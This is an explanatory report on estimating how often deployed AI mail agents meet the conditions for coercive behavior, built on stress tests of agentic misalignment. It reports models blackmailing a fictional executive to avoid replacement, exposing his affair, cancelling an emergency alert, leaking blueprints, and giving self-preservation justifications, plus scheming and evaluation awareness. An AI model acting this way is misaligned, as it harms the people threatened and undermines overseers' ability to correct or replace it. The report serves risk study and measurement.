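# Estimating how often deployed AI agents meet the preconditions for coercive behavior

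## What coercive behavior by an AI agent is, and which conditions it needs

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions such as sending email, running code or editing files. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, calendars and shared drives to sort messages, answer routine ones and follow up on late payments. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models from several developers had blackmailed a fictional executive in tests where they handled a company's email. A firm that lets an agent read its mail has reason to ask how likely its agent is to do the same.

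In the tests, the agent found a damaging secret, learned that the company was about to replace it, and could send mail that nobody checked. The tests did not measure how often an agent in an ordinary office ends up in that position. Estimating that frequency requires settling some definitions first, because they affect the estimate a good deal.

### Agents and episodes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A mail agent's sensors are the messages and files it can open, and its effectors are its tools. Anthropic has used two narrower definitions. Its study of how people use agents counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Its April 2026 post, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, also requires that the model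 direct its own processes and tool use rather than follow a fixed script. A model that can issue a refund at one set step of a script is an agent under the study's definition but not under the post's. The study's wider definition is safer for counting coercion, since a scripted system that can write and send free text can also send a threat.

The same post divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment, including the files and systems the agent can reach. This division matters for the firm's question because two offices may run the same model and still differ widely in what their agents read and how they can act on it.

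An episode is one run of an agent on one task from start to finish. It is the natural unit for counting, but its boundaries can be unclear in practice. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests from its business customers' software into sessions, so even the model's developer cannot always tell where an episode begins and ends. A mail agent that runs all year has no obvious finish, so the firm has to choose how to divide the run into episodes. Dividing it by working day puts a secret that the agent reads in the morning and a shutdown notice that it reads after lunch in the same episode. Dividing it by message separates them, so the dangerous combination seems not to occur.

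### Threats, retaliation and disclosure

Coercive behavior means threatening a person with harm, or inflicting it, to force a decision. Blackmail is coercion through a conditional threat to reveal damaging information. Kiener's *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophical debate, describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply with a demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* add that the speaker must intend the condition to influence what the listener does. For example, "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" contains a condition but no demand.

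Much unpleasant behavior is not coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling, so an agent that begs the IT manager for another month is not coercing him. Warnings are not coercion either. "If you switch on Friday, the open orders will be lost" is ordinary persuasion when the switch itself would cause the loss, but it becomes a threat if the agent would delete the orders.

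Suppose a finance director has decided to replace his firm's mail agent, and his inbox holds evidence both of an affair and of false accounts. The agent could respond in several ways:

| What the agent does | Coercive behavior? | Blackmail? |
|---|---|---|
| Argues that the new system is worse | No | No |
| Tells the director to cancel the switch or his wife will hear of the affair | Yes | Yes |
| Locks the director out of his files until he cancels | Yes | No |
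| Tells his wife, with no demand, so that the crisis stops the switch | Yes | No |
| Tells his wife after the switch is final, to punish him | No (retaliation) | No |
| Reports the false accounts to the auditor because they are false | No (whistleblowing) | No |
| Tells the director to cancel or the auditor will hear of the accounts | Yes | Yes |

Retaliation is harm done after a decision to punish it. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing to an authority or another party who can act on it. Either may be a serious failure in an office agent, and a firm may well care more about an unauthorized letter to a regulator than about a clumsy threat. But neither sets a condition or tries to force the director's choice. The last row of the table shows how small a change would make such an act coercive. Kiener gives a similar case, in which someone threatens to report another person's crimes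 unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but on one family of views, the improper link between the report and the demand makes the threat blackmail.

The two letters to the wife are harder to tell apart because their wording may be identical. They differ in purpose, which an observer has to infer from the timing or from the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, and that reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the act. Anthropic does not class a message to the executive's wife as blackmail, although it still treats it as concerning. A count of blackmail alone is therefore lower than a count of coercive behavior over the same transcripts.

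Hints cause a similar problem. Anthropic counts a message that alludes to the executive's personal situation and sets a deadline as attempted blackmail, even when it never states the threat outright, but a stricter reader might not. An agent could also ask a colleague to apply the pressure, and a search of the agent's mail to the director would then find nothing. Automated grading has to reduce all these cases to yes or no. In Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a version of the test in the UK AI Security Institute's open collection of model evaluations, another AI model reads each response and scores it one or zero.

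### Who makes the demand, and whether it works

An AI agent that collects debts may write "pay by Friday or we go to court" a hundred times a day. Philosophers disagree about whether this is coercion. On what Kiener calls moralised views, a proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate, so a lawful payment demand is not coercive. Non-moralised views leave legitimacy out of the definition, and on some of them even a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercive. The moralised definition is more practical for the firm, because a count of coercive messages that ignored legitimacy would consist almost entirely of payment reminders.

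Extortion that a criminal orders an agent to carry out is also coercion, but the demand is the criminal's, and it can happen without a threat to the agent or a conflict of goals. Anthropic's tests concern what it calls agentic misalignment, in which the model chooses a harmful act that nobody asked for. A count of incidents that mixed the two would be useless for estimating how often agents act against the people they work for.

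Kiener reports that most theorists treat "coerce" as a success verb, so a director who ignores the threat and goes ahead with the switch has not been coerced. Others look at the technique and count the attempt. The stress tests count attempts, since the scenario has no live executive who could give in. Figures from real offices are comparable with the test results only if they include threats that failed.

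Legal categories differ even more. Under the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. The demand is an offence whatever the victim does next. But the Act limits gain and loss to money or other property, and an agent's continued operation is neither, so a threat meant only to stop a shutdown may not count as blackmail. In the United States, the blackmail section of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code covers threats to inform on a violation of federal law in return for money or another valuable thing, which excludes a threat to reveal an affair. A neighboring section covers threats to a person's reputation, but only if the sender intends to extort money or something else of value.

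New York's offence of coercion requires no payment. The older text, in Justia's *Coercion In The Second Degree* (2006), covers anyone who gets another person to act, or refrain from acting, by making them fear that a secret will be revealed if they refuse. The newer version, in FindLaw's *Coercion in the third degree*, extends to acts calculated to harm someone's reputation or personal relationships. The older wording, "compels or induces", suggests that the victim has to give in. So the email that forces the director to keep the agent may be coercion in New York without being blackmail in London. These laws apply only to persons, but they matter for counting because a search of court records or of incident files sorted by offence could miss most of what the stress tests record as blackmail.

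### The four preconditions

A precondition is a feature of the situation that a given kind of coercion needs, or that makes it much more likely. Four preconditions recur in the tests.

Leverage is information or access that an agent could use to harm someone whose decision it wants to change. In an office, this might be a message about an affair, a medical letter, or a padded expense claim in the director's sent mail. It can also be a permission, such as the right to delete a shared drive. An agent with the personnel files of five hundred employees has leverage over the replacement decision only if those files contain something that could hurt the person making that decision.

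A replacement threat is information reaching the agent that the people in charge will shut it down, replace it or restrict it. For example, an assistant that sorts an office inbox might read the IT manager's note telling all staff that the office will switch to another vendor's assistant on Monday. The information need not be true. Anthropic warns that an agent may act on fraudulent or misread information, so a phishing email or a joke about shutting the agent down could also be a replacement threat.

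A goal conflict is a clash between the goal the agent was given and what the people in charge now want. For example, a sales agent may have instructions to keep every customer from cancelling, and then read that the new head of sales intends to drop the small accounts. This conflict involves no threat to the agent. It arises whenever a company changes its plans without updating the agent's instructions.

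The remaining precondition is action without human review. Human review means that a person sees an action and can stop it before it takes effect. Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an office manager might let the agent read the calendar freely but still approve every invitation it sends. If she tires of the prompts and switches sending to "always allow", the precondition is present. It may be present even before she changes the setting because, as Anthropic acknowledges, users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and an approval she clicks without reading is not review. If the person who approves an email is also the person it threatens, the threat reaches them on the approval screen whether or not they approve it.

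Leverage and unreviewed action give the agent the means to coerce, while a replacement threat or a goal conflict gives it a motive. Inspect Evals has separate settings for the goal conflict and the threat, and the threat can be replacement, restriction or none. None of its listed options for the blackmail scenario removes the affair from the emails or has a person review the agent's messages before they are sent. An estimate for real offices therefore has to state whether it counts cases with all four conditions or cases with both means and at least one motive, since the second group must be at least as common. The list of conditions is also incomplete, and Anthropic does not claim that threats and goal conflicts are the only possible causes.

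An agent can use information in a company's systems only if it notices it. It has to open the relevant messages, understand that they concern it, and recognize that the man with the secret is the one who signs the order to replace it. An agent that searches the mailbox only for invoices may miss all of this. An agent that reads about the affair on Monday but keeps no memory between runs will not remember it when the shutdown notice arrives on Friday. The agent also needs a channel to the person it would threaten, such as email, office chat or a comment on a shared document. A model that can only write summaries for its user can write a threat but cannot send it to anyone else.

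### Two quantities

Exposure frequency is the share of real episodes in which the preconditions are present together. Conditional propensity is the probability that an agent coerces when they are present. Road safety analysts similarly separate miles driven from accidents per mile. A driver with a high accident rate on ice may never have an accident on ice if he lives where it doesn't freeze, while a careful driver who covers enough icy miles may eventually have one. The firm with the mail agent has read about conditional propensity but knows very little about its own exposure frequency.

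Stress tests provide evidence about conditional propensity, which is how often a model behaves coercively when the preconditions are met. In a stress test, experimenters put a model in a situation designed to bring out harmful behavior, so they create the preconditions themselves. The results are an imperfect guide, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its propensity in a real office may differ from the measured one. Data on how people use agents provide evidence about exposure, which is how often the preconditions are met, and especially about how often agents act without review. These data are much less informative about how often agents encounter secrets and shutdown notices, because those depend on what the messages contain, not on which tools the agent calls.

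Public incident reports and developers' monitoring of their own agents record coercive acts themselves, so they bear on both quantities at once. The number of acts they record also depends on detection probability, the chance that a coercive act is noticed and recorded. For example, a director who receives a threat about his affair has an obvious reason to delete it and tell no one.

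## How exposure and conditional propensity combine into an expected number of events

The firm with the mail agent can combine its two quantities by multiplying them:

**expected events = episodes × exposure frequency × conditional propensity**

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 episodes a year, one episode in 5,000 meets all the preconditions, and the agent acts coercively in 10% of those. Multiplying these gives an expected 0.2 coercive events a year, or about one every five years. This is an average over many such years, so most individual years would have none.

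The firm cannot estimate how many threats to expect from measures of the model alone. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), for example, scores models by multiplying three averages from tests: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. That score can be used to rank models, but it has no term for how often a model meets the preconditions for coercion.

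### One test rate cannot stand for every situation

Exposed episodes differ a good deal from one another. In one, the agent learns of an affair and of its own replacement that same evening. In another, it sees a padded taxi receipt and a note that the firm may review its software next spring. The general form of the calculation treats these separately:

**expected events = N × Σ P(s) × P(coercion | s)**

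N is the number of episodes and s is a kind of situation. P(s) is the share of episodes of that kind, and P(coercion | s) is the probability that the agent coerces in such an episode. Σ means adding up the results for all kinds of situation.

Suppose that 1,000 exposed episodes occur in a year. Twenty resemble the evening of the affair, and the agent coerces in half of them, which gives 10 events. The other 980 resemble the taxi receipt, and the agent coerces in one in 1,000, which gives about one more. Applying the 50% rate to all 1,000 episodes would give 500 events instead of about 11. Multiplying the number of exposed episodes by a single propensity gives the right answer only if that propensity is an average over real exposed situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

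Stress tests don't provide that average, because researchers choose the situations for another purpose. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how features of a situation change the rate at which models take actions that people would disapprove of. They typically saw no such actions in the first versions of their tests, so they had to modify the tests to get some. They therefore study how the rate changes when one feature changes, and they doubt that results from tests tuned this way carry over to natural settings.

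*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept a scenario only if at least one of the models used for screening schemed in it, meaning that the model covertly pursued a goal its users did not want. In those scenarios, models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs without a long-term goal in their instructions, and in 74% to 81% with one. Because the scenarios were selected this way, neither range can be used as the propensity of an agent in an ordinary office. The gap between the ranges shows how much one line of instructions can matter, at least for scheming, which is a broader category than coercion.

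The short product also leaves out coercion in episodes that lack the preconditions. The risk in each may be tiny, but these episodes far outnumber those that meet the preconditions. At a rate of one in 100 million, a billion of them would add ten expected events.

### Splitting exposure into steps

Nobody has a direct figure for how often all the preconditions coincide, but an estimator can split exposure into a chain:

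**exposure frequency = P(leverage) × P(threat or conflict | leverage) × P(no review | leverage and threat or conflict)**

The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the share of episodes with a replacement threat or a goal conflict, counting only episodes in which the agent already has leverage. This share may differ greatly from the share among all episodes. The third term is the share without human review among episodes that have both leverage and a threat or conflict.

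*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same method for cyberattacks, breaking an attack into tactics and multiplying their probabilities, each conditional on the one before. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of threat intelligence from which to estimate such probabilities. They are much harder to estimate for coercion by AI agents, which has no such catalogue or historical data.

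The numbers in the following example are invented, only to show how the arithmetic works. Agents run a billion episodes a year. They have leverage in one episode in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those episodes also contains a replacement threat or a goal conflict. No human reviews the agent's actions in a quarter of the episodes that meet both conditions. The right-hand column changes one assumption, making a threat or conflict 100 times more likely when the agent has leverage.

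| | Threat or conflict in 1 of 1,000 episodes with leverage | Threat or conflict in 1 of 10 episodes with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| With leverage | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Also with a threat or conflict | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Also without human review | 250 | 25,000 |
| Expected events if propensity is 1% | 2.5 | 250 |
| Expected events if propensity is 50% | 125 | 12,500 |

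The result is a hundred times higher in the right column, but a survey that counted each condition separately would show almost no difference. Suppose that, in both columns, one in 1,000 of the episodes *without* leverage contains a threat or conflict. The share among all episodes is then 1 in 1,000 on the left and about 1.1 in 1,000 on the right. Multiplying the two separate shares would therefore give an answer close to the left-hand result for both columns.

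Some dependence of this kind seems likely, because an agent with broad access is more likely to encounter both secrets and shutdown notices. The finance director's mailbox holds his private messages and his correspondence about which software to buy, so an agent that reads his mail is far more likely to see both than an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries.

Dependence can also lower the figure. A firm that gives an agent access to its director's mail may insist on approving everything the agent sends. If only one in 40 of those sensitive episodes went without review, instead of one in four, the number of exposed episodes in the left-hand column would fall from 250 to 25. The two effects could partly cancel, but knowing which is larger would require data on how often the conditions occur together.

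### The chance of at least one event

A regulator or an insurer may care less about the average number of events than about whether any will happen. If each of N exposed episodes independently has probability p of coercion, the chance that none leads to coercion is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

With 250 exposed episodes, a propensity of 1% gives a 92% chance of at least one event. The chance falls to 22% at a propensity of 0.1% and to about 2.5% at 0.01%. It almost equals the expected number of events, N × p, when that number is much smaller than one. As N × p grows, the chance approaches certainty and gives little information about how many events there will be.

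The formula also works if N counts all episodes, exposed or not, and p is the probability of coercion in any one of them. The two versions are easy to mix up. Using a billion total episodes with a stress-test rate, for example, assumes that every episode meets the stress test's conditions.

### Counting in different units

All the factors in the chain have to refer to the same unit. Suppose a developer finds that a quarter of its agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message) run without review. If each episode contained 20 independent calls, 99.7% of episodes would include at least one that nobody reviewed. The chain should use the probability that nobody reviews the particular call that sends the threat, which neither percentage measures.

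The rate of misbehavior can depend heavily on the unit counted. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied AI agents that traded with one another in long simulations. Automated judges classed 12.58% of the agents' 2,583 emails as misaligned. Even excluding false factual claims, 17 of the 20 simulations contained misaligned emails. The email rate alone would therefore lead readers to badly underestimate how many simulations were affected.

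The same difficulty arises between episodes and deployments, where a deployment is one agent that an organization has installed and keeps running. Suppose the billion invented episodes come from a million deployments with 1,000 episodes each. If agents have leverage in one episode in 1,000, the agent in every deployment could be finding a secret about once a year, or 1,000 deployments could have a compromising file in a folder that the agent opens every day, while the others have nothing. The expected number of events may be the same in both cases, but in the second a few firms carry all the risk, so a particular firm can learn very little about its own risk from the average.

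Self-driving cars raise the same problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the crash reports that companies must file with the U.S. road safety regulator. These reports count crashes without adjusting for miles driven. Dividing by miles helps, as in an analysis of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. But Lin and colleagues add that a comparison with human drivers must also match geography, road type and operating conditions. For mail agents, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of episodes in which coercion was possible, which nobody has counted.

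### Differences between models and prompts

Offices run different models under different instructions, so a single propensity doesn't show how much propensity varies between them. The regression that Järviniemi and colleagues use suggests one way to think about the effect of instructions. In it, each feature of the situation multiplies the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by some number.

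Suppose a model coerces in 50% of runs of a stress test (odds of 1 to 1), and an ordinary office lacks four features of the test that each doubled the odds. If the effects combine as the regression assumes, the odds in the office are 1 to 16, a rate of about 6%. If ten such features are missing, the rate is about 0.1%. The features need not be dramatic. Järviniemi and colleagues found that instructions to act independently and explicit warnings against acting in ways that people would not approve of had among the largest effects.

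Differences between models also matter because many offices may run the same one. In the earlier example of 250 exposed episodes, the average propensity of 1% might reflect uncertainty about a single model that all the offices use, with an even chance that it never coerces and an even chance that it coerces in 2% of exposed episodes. The expected number of events is still 2.5, but the chance of at least one falls from 92% to about 50%. If the model never coerces, there are no events, and if it has the 2% propensity, there are five on average. Episodes that share a model are not independent trials, and a new version of the model can change the propensity in all of them at once.

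### Agents that create their own exposure

Exposure depends partly on the agent's own behavior, which the discussion so far has left out. An agent chooses which files to open, so the leverage term depends on both whether something damaging is within the agent's reach and whether the agent finds it.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, report exposure separately from behavior in a study of agents that do everyday tasks in a user's personal apps, such as changing a password. One hazard they test is a message from someone other than the user that asks the agent to change its task. They plant a cue in the agent's environment and define exposure as the share of runs in which the text reaches the agent. In 195 of their 206 scenarios, they also added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, so that it would encounter the cues.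 A real mail agent has no such sentence guiding it toward a secret, and a more thorough agent may encounter more secrets simply because it reads more.

A worse possibility is that the agent searches for leverage *because* it has read a shutdown notice. In the invented example, a million episodes contain a threat or conflict. Suppose the agent searches the files for something to use against the decision-maker in one in 100 of these episodes, and one in 50 of those searches succeeds. That makes 200 episodes, of which 50 are not reviewed. An agent that searched for leverage is presumably more willing to use it, so suppose the propensity in those 50 is 50%. They add 25 expected events, ten times the 2.5 from the 250 accidental exposures at a propensity of 1%.

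A test that places the secret in the agent's inbox at the start cannot measure how often an agent finds it by searching, because the test skips the search. A survey of what agents happen to read in normal work cannot measure this either. The estimate has to count the search in either exposure or conditional propensity, and studies that measure each factor separately could easily leave it out of both.

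An agent may also find leverage among its own tools. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent tools that it could repurpose to pressure another agent reviewing its requests. Some of the tools could cause operational trouble for the reviewing agent, and others could raise the risk of reputational or financial harm to a named person. Most of the models that coerced made explicit threats, including threats to harm that person. The agent had been told to coerce, so the result concerns ability rather than propensity. Still, it suggests that an estimator who searched only mailboxes for affairs and false accounts would miss some of the leverage agents have through their tools.

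### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose the exposure chain is right in form, but an estimator knows each of its three terms, and the propensity, only to within a tenfold range. Each factor could then be about three times lower or higher than its central value. In the invented example with a propensity of 10%, the central estimate is 25 events. The expected number is 0.25 if all four factors are at the bottom of their ranges and 2,500 if all four are at the top, which is a ten-thousandfold range.

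That is the extreme case. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the widths of independent ranges combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four tenfold ranges give a hundredfold one, here from 2.5 to 250 events. Independence is hard to justify, though, when the same automated classifier looks for both secrets and shutdown notices in the same mail, because it will undercount both if it overlooks veiled language.

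Estimating one factor more precisely therefore narrows the overall range only partly. If researchers measured the propensity exactly, the hundredfold range would shrink to about fiftyfold, because more blackmail tests would not reduce the uncertainty in the other three terms.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small test sets

Another approach skips the chain and extrapolates from a small sample of a model's behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting behavior that doesn't appear in a test of a few hundred queries but may appear among the far larger number a model receives after release.

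The estimate starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows the behavior in question. A query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one if it is run 500 times. One can measure this by running the query many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model. Elicitation probabilities can distinguish two test sets with no failures, because one may contain queries that were much more likely to fail.

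The researchers then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect these points to lie near a straight line, so the researchers fit a line and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly what the worst query in 1,000 looks like, and the extended line gives a forecast for the worst in 100,000.

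Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities in this way:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one instance of the behavior, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where every query has its own probability. It is the earlier formula without the assumption that all episodes are alike.

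Most of the tests concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

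Another set of tests comes closer to the behavior of agents. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which sought power, avoided a shutdown or copied the model's data elsewhere. They forecast how often a system prompt would make the model favor the bad answer, using only test sets in which none did. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Choosing an answer is very different from sending a threat, and the researchers caution that these choices may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

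The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers tested it on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Both limits matter for mail agents. If the firm fed a few hundred blackmail scenarios into the method, it would get a forecast of the worst blackmail scenario in 100,000, which covers conditional propensity but not exposure. To forecast events in its own office, it would need a sample of its agent's real episodes. But in the invented example only one episode in four million is exposed, so a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 4,000 of containing an exposed episode. The forecast would describe ordinary office work, which may not predict what the agent does when it holds a secret and faces replacement.

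*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low when real use contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. On real chat prompts that carried a toxicity label, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. The paper's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which a firm that buys its agent from a developer usually cannot do.

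They also applied the method to an agent, a small program that moves across a grid toward a goal and has to avoid traps. They believe this is the method's first use outside language models. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps, so a test set of 96 usually had no such grid, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. Their training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14. The grid is a good model of the statistical problem because the danger lies in a rare kind of situation, but it lacks preconditions for coercion such as secrets, an inbox and someone to threaten.

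### Replaying real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, estimates the whole sum without extrapolating. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last response and have a new model write another. The share of bad responses from the new model is the forecast. Because the conversations are a representative sample, each kind of situation appears about as often as it does in real use, so the method doesn't require a separate estimate of P(s).

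Across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates the researchers measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The researchers used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees to extend the method to agents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to forecast, so another model imitated the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. Of these methods, this one is closest to what the mail agent's owner needs, but the tasks involved coding rather than office mail. At the invented rate of one exposed episode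 in four million, 120,000 runs would also contain only 0.03 exposed episodes on average.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for the extra weight. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies a similar idea to the outputs of language models, warns that estimates can become very unstable when the altered sample largely misses some of the ways a failure can happen.

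Applying the approach to coercion would mean running the agent through many episodes with secrets and shutdown notices, then scaling each result down to match how often that situation occurs in real offices. Existing stress tests are something like the first step. The second requires P(s), the frequency of each situation, which the firm did not have at the start.

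## What stress tests show about behavior once the conditions are present

The best-known measurement of conditional propensity grew out of a demonstration. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.6 control of a screen and mouse, named it Alex, and put it in charge of email at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model read emails showing that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and replace it with a system that had a more global focus. It then found a message to Johnson from a woman with whom he was having an affair. The model listed five options, from accepting the shutdown to telling every employee about the affair. It chose to email Johnson, hinting at the affair and giving him seven minutes to respond.

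Running a desktop this way was too cumbersome for hundreds of trials. So for the main experiment, published in June 2025, Anthropic supplied the emails as text and prompted each model to deliberate before acting. It ran 100 trials on each of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. It classified the transcripts mainly with Claude Sonnet 3.7, plus some simple text matching. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and 12 of the 16 models did so in more than half. GPT-4o did so in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

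### How the scenario closed off other options

Those rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the scenario. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. Several revisions removed harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, so an honest appeal looked hopeless. They also implied that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, so nobody could overrule him in time. His likely successors shared his views, so getting him fired would achieve little.

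Anthropic wanted the model to choose between blackmail and failure because limiting misbehavior to one category makes models easier to compare. The test therefore measures how likely blackmail is when the preconditions hold *and* the agent sees no other way out. A mail agent in a real office could ask the IT manager for a delay or send the director a list of reasons to keep it, and Anthropic reports that models preferred ethical routes when they had them. If only one exposed episode in 20 leaves the agent without a harmless option, and it coerces in 96% of those but only 0.1% of the others, its propensity across all exposed episodes is about 5%.

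The layout of the evidence may also have raised the rates. The prompts placed the important facts close together, while in a real mailbox thousands of unrelated emails might separate the affair from the shutdown notice. Anthropic compares this layout to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later in the play. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI character in one.

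The blackmail rate also excludes other forms of coercion. Instead of blackmailing Kyle, Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to his wife, posing as an automated security alert, so that a crisis at home would distract him from the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash told all employees about the affair to destroy his standing. Neither run would count as blackmail under the grading instructions for this test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026).

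### Removing the threat or the goal conflict

The researchers next took the motives apart. To test a replacement threat alone, they gave the model no goal, and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities and better performance. To test a goal conflict alone, they moved to a military contractor whose new direction clashed with the agent's instructions. A supposed competitor asked the agent for confidential blueprints, and the emails guaranteed that nobody would shut the agent down or restrict it. Here are Anthropic's results for eight of the 16 models:

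| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking blueprints, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

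Averaged over all 16 models, blackmail fell from about 62% to about 33% when the researchers removed the goal conflict, but the effect varied widely by model. The threat alone was almost enough to produce blackmail in Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone without the goal conflict.

The models that blackmailed without a goal conflict produced various justifications. Some outputs included the argument that the model had served the company well, so shutting it down must be bad for the company. Others included the concern that the new system might not really have the same priorities, or that Kyle could not be trusted because of the affair. Some included the claim that self-preservation was critical, without an argument for it. Anthropic could not tell how much each reason contributed.

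The last column of the table covers leaking blueprints to a competitor, which is not coercion because it doesn't force anyone's decision. The results show that a goal conflict alone can lead a model to harm its employer, but they don't include a blackmail rate for that condition. The exposure chain in the previous section counts a threat *or* a conflict, so the evidence for including conflicts is less direct.

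When the researchers removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only harmful act was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. Leverage and the freedom to act were not enough to produce blackmail in these runs. That is good news for offices, where agents must often read secrets when nobody plans to replace them. But a model with a true rate of 1% would show no cases in 100 runs more than a third of the time. In the invented example, agents held leverage without review in roughly 250,000 episodes. If one in 10,000 of those led to coercion without any threat or conflict, they would add 25 events, and a test of 100 runs would almost certainly show no cases at that rate.

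Anthropic also built a version that it calls extremely contrived, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the agent can cancel the alert to the emergency services. Among ten models, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94% of runs and blackmailed in 79%, while Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% and blackmailed in 96%. Since the worse act did not always have the lower rate, an estimator cannot treat the blackmail rate as a ceiling for more serious harm in other scenarios.

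### Instructions, goals and names

Small changes in wording affected the results almost as much as the motives did. In the espionage scenario, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals. The model leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic added direct instructions not to jeopardize human safety and not to use personal affairs as leverage. Claude Opus 4 still committed blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96% without the instructions.

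Wording can also make blackmail more likely. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 22 models run through the same scenario in the Inspect version of the test. Permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%. This fits Järviniemi and colleagues' finding that instructions to act independently have some of the largest effects on misbehavior.

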